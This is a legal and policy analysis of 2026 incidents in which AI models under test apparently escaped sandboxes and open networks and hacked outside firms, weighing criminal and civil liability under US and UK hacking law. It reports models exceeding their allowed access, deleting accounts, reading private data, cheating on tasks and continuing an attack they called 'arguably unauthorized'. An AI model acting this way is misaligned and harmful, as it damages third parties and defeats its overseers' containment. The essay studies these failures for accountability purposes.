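| Irregular's tests, January to July | Irregular, for four labs | Open by mistake | Irregular ran the network; labs shared the checking and monitoring | Several unnamed outside firms and some of their users |

"Barrier" has to cover more than a network setting here. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had let the agent use the internet, so only the agent's restraint, OpenAI's supervision and the outside systems' own security protected those systems. The portal had a flaw that Services Australia could have fixed, but leaving it unfixed did not give anyone permission to exploit it.

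Control matters because whoever has it can inspect the barrier, repair it or stop the work, and usually holds the logs that show what went wrong. It doesn't settle who is liable, but it narrows the possibilities. Hugging Face has one obvious company to pursue, because OpenAI chose the models, built the sandbox and restarted the tests, and so has no evaluator to share the blame with.

A firm hit through Irregular's network is in a weaker position. It would need to know which company had promised to keep the network closed, but the published accounts don't make that clear. Irregular can say that the labs should have checked, and the labs can say that they paid a specialist to get this right. The outside firm has no contract with either side and can't easily see the contract between Irregular and the labs.

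UK AISI has said it left internet access on deliberately, so it can't blame a misunderstanding. The dispute would be over whether that decision was reasonable in late July, when OpenAI had just shown what such models could do. I expect the institute's openness to count in its favour with the public, but its report is also a detailed record of what it failed to do.

The Medicare breach fits least well with proposals aimed at evaluators. It involved no evaluator or hacking test, so better contracts or stricter rules for test networks would not have prevented it. A duty on whoever operates the agent, such as Australia's possible "failure to prevent" offence, could cover the breach.

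Sorting the intrusions by barrier leaves out the model, which a lab trained in every case. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders from Irregular's and UK AISI's networks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so from OpenAI's sandbox and UK AISI's network. UK AISI's figures suggest that the choice of model matters. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models had the same internet access and stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs, though some of them may just have been less capable.

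## What do people mean when they say the law has a gap?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, and within days lawyers, reporters and academics were arguing about whether existing law covers an AI model that attacks someone. The broadest complaint is that no existing framework addresses AI models as autonomous security actors. Most people who wrote about the cases in late July and August made narrower claims. Some doubted that anyone had committed a crime, while others were more troubled that nobody had to report what happened. A few thought existing law was fully adequate.

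Most of this commentary also came out before OpenAI's long account of the warnings it had missed and before Anthropic's September experiments, so some of the facts it relies on now look different.

### Hacking laws written for human attackers

The UK's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act, dates from 1990. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in July that this was long before anyone contemplated agents that find and exploit flaws at speed. The firm sees a "potential legislative gap" over whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. It thinks the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), would probably prohibit what OpenAI's models did if a person had done it, but no individual directed the models.

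American firms raised the same problem. Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly be committing a crime, but that an agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the "actor" is an AI agent. TechCrunch's reporters, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?*, called liability for an agent's hack "much murkier" than for a human's.

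The age of the statutes is only part of the gap. Hacking crimes generally require both an act and a mental element, and in these cases no one party clearly had both. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, but nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic or Irregular knew at the time. The model carried out the act but cannot stand trial, and the engineers, who can, didn't choose the target. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, calls what OpenAI's models did cybercrime, but accepting that description still leaves open whom to charge.

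Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless (UW Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026). Other legal experts expressed similar doubts in September, because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the models to break into other networks (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

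The Carnegie Endowment (2026) raised this worry earlier in July, before the disclosures, when it wrote about Moltbook, a platform for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts, or nearly ninety each. A misconfigured database had leaked the agents' access tokens, and Carnegie saw this as a governance problem as well as a technical failure. When one person runs ninety agents, it is hard to treat everything an agent does as that person's decision.

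Still, a case that prosecutors would struggle to prove is different from a gap in the statute. Prosecutors could charge an engineer who deliberately aimed a model at a victim. The difficulty is mostly with accidents, which criminal law often leaves to the civil courts on purpose. Mishcon de Reya's wording is careful because whether careless release *should* be an offence is a question for Parliament. Anyone drafting such an offence would also have to take care with the word "release", since OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

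### Serious incidents that nobody has to report

Whitford (2026) described a different gap in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, published by the regulatory news service MLex on 7 August. Whitford said US lawmakers had to work out what to do about serious incidents in testing and training "that don't pose an imminent catastrophic risk". This complaint is about who learns of such incidents, and it applies whether or not anyone is guilty.

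State laws on the most capable models require developers to report only the most serious incidents. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers don't have to report smaller break-ins either, even though these may be the best available warning of a larger one. Arnold and Llerena's July commentary for the Institute for Law & AI describes one such warning. Months before the hack, METR had found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. That harmed nobody outside the test, but OpenAI's models were also trying to cheat when they broke into Hugging Face.

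Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI later told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events would qualify for reporting. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of that article, adds that governments cannot use existing AI laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so they have to use investigative powers from other laws or sue.

How the 2026 cases became public supports this view. Outside researchers exposed the RubyGems attack, and Google spoke only after a newspaper prompted it. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, adds that no law requires a lab to go back through its old tests, so a lab that never does would have nothing to report even under a strict reporting duty. Anthropic found its four incidents because it searched.

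A decent argument for a high threshold is that it limits the volume of reports. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, mentions one account that puts similar misbehaviour by the labs' models at tens of thousands of incidents. An agency that received a report on each would probably learn very little. But a threshold can be lower than catastrophe and still be selective. For instance, a law could require a report only when a model has entered someone else's system without permission, which would cover all the Irregular cases but not METR's fake screenshot.

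Reporting also comes after the damage. In October, Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases. That calls for supervision, since a lab could comply with every reporting law without anyone checking its test networks.

### "AI did it" as an excuse

Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity and data-protection lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, does not think the law has a gap. *Excuses like 'AI did it' don't exist* (Lyons, 2026) reports his view that existing laws on both sides of the Atlantic probably make the operator liable when an AI system escapes its sandbox and breaches a third party. He applies this to customers as well as labs. He warns that a company using somebody else's model for security testing is "fully liable if something goes wrong" and has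 little chance of recovering its losses from the vendor because of disclaimers in the contract.

This position is attractive because nobody has to decide what the model intended. English law takes a similar starting point, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. The law firm summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology. AI systems have no legal personality, so a person or company has to answer for the harm, and the taskforce thinks the common law can generally handle this. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* says the critical moment is when an agent leaves its authorised environment and starts interacting with the systems of someone who has not consented.

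Others think the law already has a stricter rule available. Tech Policy Press published an argument for treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, a category in US law for which a defendant can owe compensation even after taking reasonable care. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made a comparison to Tucker with someone who keeps a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. That person is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone, because they knew that it could. Nelson wasn't sure the comparison fully fit the models, and also called the situation a "Wild West".

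Kolochenko's rule works well for Hugging Face, but it is much less clear who "the operator" was in Irregular's tests, where the lab controlled the model and Irregular controlled the network. Kolochenko's warning about borrowed models seems to apply to Irregular, but Irregular was testing the model for the company that made it, which is not the usual relationship between a customer and a software vendor. Mercer, who also quotes Kolochenko, says it is unsettled whether the evaluator, the lab or both owe the main legal duty to the outside firms.

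People who expect someone to pay also disagree on the terms. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* says claimants might be able to sue the maker of the agent, the company that deployed it or even the company it breached, and that the defendants could then sue each other. That complexity could deter a small firm with a modest loss from suing.

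### Does talk of rogue AI serve the labs?

Klonick (2026), *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Lawfare, 29 July), focuses less on whether the law has a gap than on who is describing it. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, distinguishes three reactions to the Hugging Face intrusion. Enthusiasts, including Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, were impressed by the models. Delangue called the attack on his company "quite mind-blowing". People worried about human extinction were both impressed and alarmed. Security specialists tended to blame OpenAI's engineering. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the intrusion "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

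Klonick mostly sides with the security specialists. She argues that OpenAI's disclosure presents a control failure as proof of an extraordinarily capable product, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI also brought its victim into a programme that gives defenders access to the same models. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so helps sell the product. She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the breach.

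Klonick argues that lawmakers who believe the machine was too powerful will favor rules that restrain powerful machines, such as the kill-switch bill that two congressmen unveiled the day after the disclosure. Those rules do little about a company that switched off its safeguards and built a poor sandbox. A bad choice would also be hard to reverse, as with cookie notices, which remain on websites although people know they are relatively ineffective. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability rules for harm to third parties.

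Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) also describes a security failure that OpenAI turned into a "PR opportunity", but argues that the implications are real and extend well beyond one company. Models can do what people ask in ways those people neither expect nor want.

The later evidence is mixed for Klonick. OpenAI's August account of missed warnings and restarted tests fits her picture of ordinary firms cutting corners. Her closing claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" holds up less well for the case she was writing about. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, those models hacked a narrow tunnel meant for downloading software tools. The claim fits Anthropic's disclosure the next day better, since Irregular's network was open. But rules about containment would not cover how a lab trains its models, and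 most of the models in UK AISI's test stayed within bounds even though they had an open way out.

### Where these views conflict

The sharpest disagreement is between Kolochenko and the lawyers who stress that hacking laws were made for humans. If responsibility requires a person who meant to break in, or at least knew of the risk, nobody may be responsible for several of these intrusions, but somebody always is if operating the system is enough. Part of this conflict is only apparent, because the law firms were writing mostly about crime and Kolochenko about paying for damage, and a company can owe compensation for something that was not a crime.

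Some of the gap remains, though. Klonick complains of "no clear liability" for harm to third parties. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential liability gaps, especially for the companies that develop models. When Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in August whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, or whether law enforcement had been in touch, none responded.

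Whitford's complaint about lesser incidents fits either position. If nobody is liable, a report to a regulator might be the only consequence of an intrusion. If the operator is always liable, the outside firm still has to learn of the break-in before it can make a claim, and the firms in Anthropic's cases had not noticed theirs. Whether Kolochenko's confidence in existing law is justified therefore depends partly on whether someone tells the victim.

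### Four questions to check separately

The claim that the law has a gap combines at least four questions, and their answers can differ for the same incident.

1. Is the conduct forbidden? This turns on the wording of the hacking laws and on what people at the lab and the evaluator knew. A court could find that a human would have been guilty and still acquit everyone who was actually involved.
2. Can the outside firm get compensation? It doesn't need a crime for this, but it does need a defendant and a loss that a court will recognise. Cleaning up a server has a price. It is harder to put one on a stranger's model having read someone's private chats.
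3. Must the lab or the evaluator tell anyone? "Anyone" could mean a regulator, the affected firm or the public, and a law may require one of these and ignore the others. In the weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, a confidential report to an AI regulator would not have helped the people running the portal.
4. Does anyone supervise the test beforehand? Klonick writes that most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to models that labs use internally. The EU AI Act is the obvious place to look for an exception.

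If the answer to any of these questions is yes, then some framework exists, but there is still a real gap if any answer is no. That gap may be much smaller than the headlines suggested.

The answers also depend on the country. Mishcon de Reya was worried about a British statute and Whitford about American lawmakers, and a problem in one country may not exist in the other. For most of the firms hit through Irregular's network, the public cannot tell which country's law applies, because the labs have not named the firms or said where they are.

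## Did anyone commit a crime?

Probably no one committed a crime, at least under the main hacking laws of the US and the UK and on the facts public by early December 2026. Both laws require someone to have meant to enter a computer without permission. Recklessness about breaking in is not enough, though both laws do punish recklessness about the damage an intruder does. Nothing public suggests that anyone at the labs or at Irregular had the required intent. OpenAI comes closest to meeting that requirement, because its staff had already seen agents get out.

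### What the US statute requires

The CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) contains several offences. The two paragraphs that best fit an AI break-in are (a)(2), which covers obtaining information, and (a)(5), which covers damage and has three parts. The official text is on govinfo (2014).

| Provision | Operative words | Mental element for the access | Mental element for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" information | Intent | None stated |
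| (a)(5)(A) | "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" | No access needed, but the sender must act knowingly | Intent |
| (a)(5)(B) | "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and so "recklessly causes damage" | Intent | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | The same intentional access, which "causes damage and loss" | Intent | None |

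Almost any computer on the internet is a protected computer, because the definition includes machines used in interstate or foreign commerce. "Damage" has a narrower meaning than usual. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, jurors decide whether the defendant impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting a user's account, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, would count as damage. Reading private chats would not, but (a)(2) covers it as a way of obtaining information.

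Under the same instruction, limb (B) requires the jury to find that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and, separately, that the defendant was reckless about the resulting impairment. It applies to someone who breaks into a hospital's server out of curiosity and crashes it with a scan they knew was risky, because they meant to access the server even though they didn't want the crash. An engineer who suspects that a test network is open and starts the test anyway is reckless about the access, and the statute has no offence for that. Limb (C) requires no fault over the damage, but it doesn't help a prosecutor much either because it still requires intentional access.

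In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2). The Senate committee explained in its report that the change would protect people who access someone else's files by mistake.

### The argument for liability

Cohen and colleagues, of the law firm Ballard Spahr, nevertheless see a plausible case under limb (B). A prosecutor could argue that a lab recklessly disregards a known risk when it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switches off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the outside world. They cite *United States v. Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* in support.

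In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread through university, government and military machines and crashed many of them, which he had not intended. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove he intended the access but not the damage. The case helps prosecutors in one way, because Morris didn't pick the individual machines or direct the program after releasing it. A lab therefore can't defend itself just by pointing out that no human chose to target Hugging Face.

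But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while the labs and Irregular believed the test network was closed. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false but is decent evidence of what Anthropic's staff thought. A better comparison would be a researcher who studies a self-copying program on a supposedly isolated network and loses it through a cable nobody noticed, a case that *Morris* doesn't settle.

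*Bowen* has the same weakness. Porsche sent a remote software update to customers' cars, and the update caused damage Porsche had not intended. The court found that the car owner who sued had adequately alleged intent, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars. *Bowen* was also a civil case at an early stage, when the court asks only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true.

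Wilful blindness may not solve this problem. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that a defendant can satisfy a knowledge requirement by consciously avoiding the facts. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech*, the defendant must believe that the fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps not to learn it. A company that skipped a check because it assumed the network was sealed has done neither. It also isn't obvious that wilful blindness can substitute for intent, which Congress put in place of knowledge.

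It is also hard to hold one company liable as the other's accomplice. Just Security notes that courts require a heightened showing of intent for secondary liability, so inadvertent or negligent help isn't enough.

### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does it?

The closest thing to a ruling on AI agents under the CFAA came on 4 August 2026, in a case between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents away, and in March it won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court.

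In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, started from the statute's word "whoever", which means a person or a company. The assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to decide who had used it to get into Amazon's computers, and concluded that the user had. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's machine and sent back instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability, even in a civil case.

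This offers only limited reassurance to a lab that has lost control of a model. No customer was involved in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI ran the model, built the sandbox and set the task, so it is the only party that could be said to have accessed Hugging Face's servers.

Irregular's tests are harder to classify because the model ran on the lab's servers, while the commands ran on machines in Irregular's network. A lab could argue that, like Perplexity, it was sending instructions to somebody else's computer. That argument is probably weak, because Perplexity's users asked the assistant to go to Amazon, but nobody at Irregular asked the model to access a third party's database.

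Smith also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control its assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained entry. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this an "undefined and currently invisible line" that a software provider might cross. A lab that trains the model, picks the version and removes its classifiers must be closer to that line than a browser company.

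The Ninth Circuit said that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and it expressly left tort claims alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini nevertheless called the decision groundbreaking in the title of *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

### Applying the law to Irregular's tests

The lab's legal position comes first, with Anthropic as the example because its account is the fullest. Claude obtained credentials, chat histories and personal data from firms without their permission, which is the conduct that (a)(2) describes. But Anthropic lacked the required intent, because it meant Claude to attack a simulated network that it had permission to attack.

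Anthropic's conduct comes close to limb (A) on its opening words, because Anthropic knew that Claude would send code and commands as part of the test. But limb (A) also requires that Anthropic intended to damage a real computer without authorisation. Limbs (B) and (C) both fail because they require intentional access without authorisation, which can't be established by showing that Anthropic was careless about checking the network, however careless it was.

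The result for Irregular is the same under all four provisions, though a prosecutor would look for different evidence. The important records would be its engineers' messages about how they set up the network. If an engineer knew that the route was open and that the invented name belonged to a real firm, starting the run would begin to look like an intended attack on that firm. Knowing only about the open route would not be enough, because an engineer can give a model internet access without intending it to break into anything.

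It could matter when each company found out, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same firm in four separate runs. If someone had read one of those transcripts and let the next run start, it would be much harder to call the later intrusions accidents. Anthropic says it didn't know about the intrusions until late July, after it had stopped testing. Irregular says the same about the open connection. The conclusion depends on whether the companies' own accounts are accurate.

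### Applying it to Hugging Face

The evidence of recklessness is much stronger against OpenAI, which let hacking tests resume in July even though one of its teams had seen agents escape in May.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit based on this history. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the complaint describes six weeks of missed or ignored warnings and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says that OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported 27. It also says that OpenAI let many agents share a misconfigured software package service. About 1,200 of them used a makeshift message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

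These are allegations, and the figure of 80 is evidence of what OpenAI knew only if enough of those cases happened before 9 July, when the agents got out. The missed warnings are more damaging because OpenAI has described several of them itself. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour, and asks whether that makes its conduct criminally reckless.

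Above the Law argues that no one committed a crime. It compares the test to a crash test, in which removing the brakes is normal, and points out that OpenAI tried to contain the model. The comparison fits switching off safeguards, but it fits restarting the tests less well, because a crash-test team whose last car went through the barrier would be expected to repair the barrier before testing again.

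Ryan Calo's doubts about a prosecution depend partly on his strict definition of recklessness. Tech Policy Lab quotes him as saying that a reckless company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. Criminal law usually sets a lower standard for recklessness, and OpenAI's conduct could meet it.

California's account still isn't enough for limb (B). It describes how badly OpenAI contained its agents and how clearly it should have seen the danger, but nothing in it suggests that anyone wanted the agents inside Hugging Face. The complaint also says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which suggests the intrusion was unintended. Alston & Bird say that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could affect the analysis of intent, and those facts may well make wilful blindness worth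 arguing. But wilful blindness requires deliberately avoiding the facts, and the leaders of OpenAI's July response apparently failed to connect two sets of facts they already had.

So recklessness now looks arguable for OpenAI but weak for the labs in Irregular's tests. Intent is still missing in every case, and because (a)(2) and all three parts of (a)(5) require it, charges under those provisions would fail against everyone.

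### When the model recognised a real target

Some of the models' output showed more awareness of what was happening than the people who started the tests had. One of OpenAI's agents described an attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued it. If a human employee had done the same, a prosecutor would use the remark as evidence of what the employee knew.

US law treats an employee's knowledge and intent as the company's when the employee is doing the job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court went further and added together what different employees knew. That could help a prosecutor connect OpenAI's May warning to its July restart. But courts are much more reluctant to combine several people's states of mind into a single intent, and all these rules depend on what people knew or intended. After the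 Perplexity ruling, a model's reasoning is better seen as a record than as an employee's thoughts.

Lowenstein Sandler takes a similar view. The firm says that a model's awareness that its targets are real may affect how investigators judge foreseeability, supervision and what happened after detection, but that it doesn't by itself settle whether any legal standard of intent is met. Whether and when a human read the transcript matters more than what the model knew.

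There is also a good reason to keep this rule. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. If a model's beliefs counted as its developer's, Anthropic could plead an honest mistake about permission, while the doubts that OpenAI's agent admitted would incriminate OpenAI. Labs would then have a legal reason to prefer models that persuade themselves that they have permission, which is the fault Anthropic found in its own.

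### What prosecutors have been told, and what they have done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. As Cohen and colleagues quote it, section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The section specifically includes people who use agents to take data that is "subsequently used for a criminal or unlawful purpose".

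Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. That seems overstated. A president can change which cases prosecutors prioritize, but not what they have to prove, and Alston & Bird say the order does not expand the CFAA. The order's wording also fits a person who directs an agent to attack a victim better than a lab whose agent searched for test answers.

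A May 2022 Justice Department policy directs federal prosecutors to decline hacking charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. If the policy still applies, a lab would cite it. But the labs' tests don't fit this definition well, because the labs were measuring their own models and had no interest in fixing the outside firms' systems. Deciding whether the tests were designed to avoid harm would also raise the same questions about the sandbox again. And the policy guides prosecutors' discretion without changing the offence.

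No criminal charge against a lab or an evaluator appears to have become public by early December. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to Lawfare. The FBI's refusal to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) neither confirms nor rules out an investigation.

State officials have acted much more visibly, mostly under other laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to see whether its safety controls had breached consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told the company to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI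 over Hugging Face breach*), but the word has no legal effect in a senator's letter.

California opened its investigation the same month and later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, also subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

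Only California is known to have sued, alleging that OpenAI is a public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. A nuisance claim helps Bonta because he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face.

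All of these inquiries concern OpenAI. The firms attacked through Irregular's network are still unnamed, which makes it harder for officials to take up their cases.

### UK law and a possible new offence

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has much the same structure. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Mishcon de Reya doubts, in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), that this intent was present in OpenAI's case. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. But the person must still know that the act itself is unauthorised, so section 3 raises the same difficulty as limb (B) of the American law.

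The obvious British example is UK AISI's own test. Its staff had listed the networks the agents could attack, and nothing in the institute's report suggests they knew the agents would attack anyone else. Their position may look worse than Irregular's because they deliberately switched on internet access, but that meant accepting a risk, which neither section makes a crime.

Mishcon de Reya had this gap in mind when it asked whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence. A recklessness offence would probably cover OpenAI and might cover UK AISI. Mishcon de Reya warned on 23 July that the next organisation in OpenAI's position would find it harder to say it could not have foreseen the consequences, and UK AISI started its test two days later. A negligence offence could also cover the labs and Irregular, since a careful company would have tested whether the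 network was really closed. English law does sometimes punish negligence, as with careless driving, but usually where people can get physically hurt. A set-up error that exposes a small firm's database is a less natural candidate.

A recklessness offence would also give companies an awkward choice about whether to document their decisions. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record every decision to lower safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence if the precautions were sensible. But the same document proves that the company saw the risk, which is half of what a prosecutor would need. Including an explicit defence for proper precautions in the offence would at least give companies a reason to keep an honest record.

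The "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering usually comes with such a defence. But if a model can't commit a crime, there is no crime for the company to have failed to prevent. Legislators would have to draft the offence so that unauthorised access itself triggers it, whether a person or a model carried it out, and then decide how much care excuses the company that was running the model.

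## Who pays when an evaluator's test harms an outside firm?

The outside firm would probably bear the cost itself, unless the lab or the evaluator chose to pay. It could sue both for negligence without proving that anyone meant to hack it. But courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss, and the two companies hold most of the evidence. The firm's other legal options under current law are harder to use.

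An invented case makes the routes easier to compare. A model under test gets out through an open network and enters a small booking company's customer database, where it copies records and deletes some accounts. The company spends $180,000 on the cleanup: $100,000 on investigators who work out what the model did, $50,000 on restoring data and rebuilding servers, and $30,000 on warning customers. The lab supplied and ran the model, and the evaluator built the network.

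### Negligence and purely financial loss

Experts quoted by Independent Tribune expect most civil claims against AI companies to rest on negligence. To win against either the lab or the evaluator, the booking company has to show that that defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates.

In Irregular's tests, carelessness looks fairly easy to prove. Two companies relied on a network they believed was closed, and neither noticed for months that it was open. Switching off the model's safeguards was defensible because the test required it, but this left the network as the main protection for everyone outside. Anthropic's account also helps a claimant prove causation. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic says the classifiers and monitoring on its released models would have blocked what the tested models did.

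The defendants would reply that nobody could have foreseen a model behaving like this. A lab could argue that with some credibility about a test in January 2026, but it would be much harder to argue about a test that started after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Independent Tribune's experts expect the argument to get weaker as incidents accumulate. California's suit over Hugging Face already argues that such behavior was foreseeable, pointing to OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a court agreed, private claimants would have a useful precedent.

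Causation is less clear when the victim's own system contributed to the harm. Lowenstein Sandler points out that Mythos 5 put its malicious package in a public library, and that the 15 systems that ran it fetched it themselves in the ordinary course of their work. A defendant could argue that a security company accepts the risk when it runs unknown code. That argument seems weak if the defendant released the malware, since a security scanner's purpose is to run unknown packages. A court might still reduce the award if the victim had been careless, for instance by protecting a database with a weak password.

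The booking company would also struggle to get the evidence. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main record of it and reviewed it only after something else prompted a search. A court can order a defendant to hand over logs, but usually only after the claimant has filed a suit with enough facts in it. Even a state can find it slow to get evidence. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

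The type of loss may be the biggest obstacle to compensation. Courts in the US and England generally don't compensate a stranger for financial loss caused by carelessness when no one was injured and no property was damaged. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from the early 1970s, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace, and the profit on it, but nothing for the four melts it couldn't start while the power was off. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Judges worry that allowing such claims could let a single careless act lead to an unlimited number of them.

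The booking company's claim therefore depends on what the model did to its data. Courts disagree about whether data is property that someone can damage. The company can argue that deleting the accounts damaged its property, and if a court agreed, the cost of the investigation would probably count as a consequence of that damage. If the model had only read and copied the records, a court could treat the whole $180,000 as a purely financial loss and award nothing. That would be odd, because an intruder that only reads files can cost just as much to investigate as one that deletes a few. Some US courts make an exception when the two sides have a special relationship, but a firm that had never heard of the test would struggle to show one.

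### Suing under the hacking laws

The CFAA covers this kind of loss much better. Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation. An ordinary business has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, so the booking company would clear the threshold easily even if the model had deleted nothing. It would have two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage. The discovery date matters to a firm that learns of a break-in only when a lab calls months later.

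But the company has to prove a violation, so it still has to show intent. A civil claimant needs to show only that intent is more likely than not, whereas a prosecutor has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The lower civil standard doesn't help much without public evidence of intent.

Section 1030(g) also excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Congress added the exclusion in 2001, and it protects companies whose products have bugs. If the booking company blamed the lab for training an unsafe model, the lab would argue that training a model is designing software. The booking company could avoid the exclusion by blaming how the lab and the evaluator ran the test, but it would still have to prove intent.

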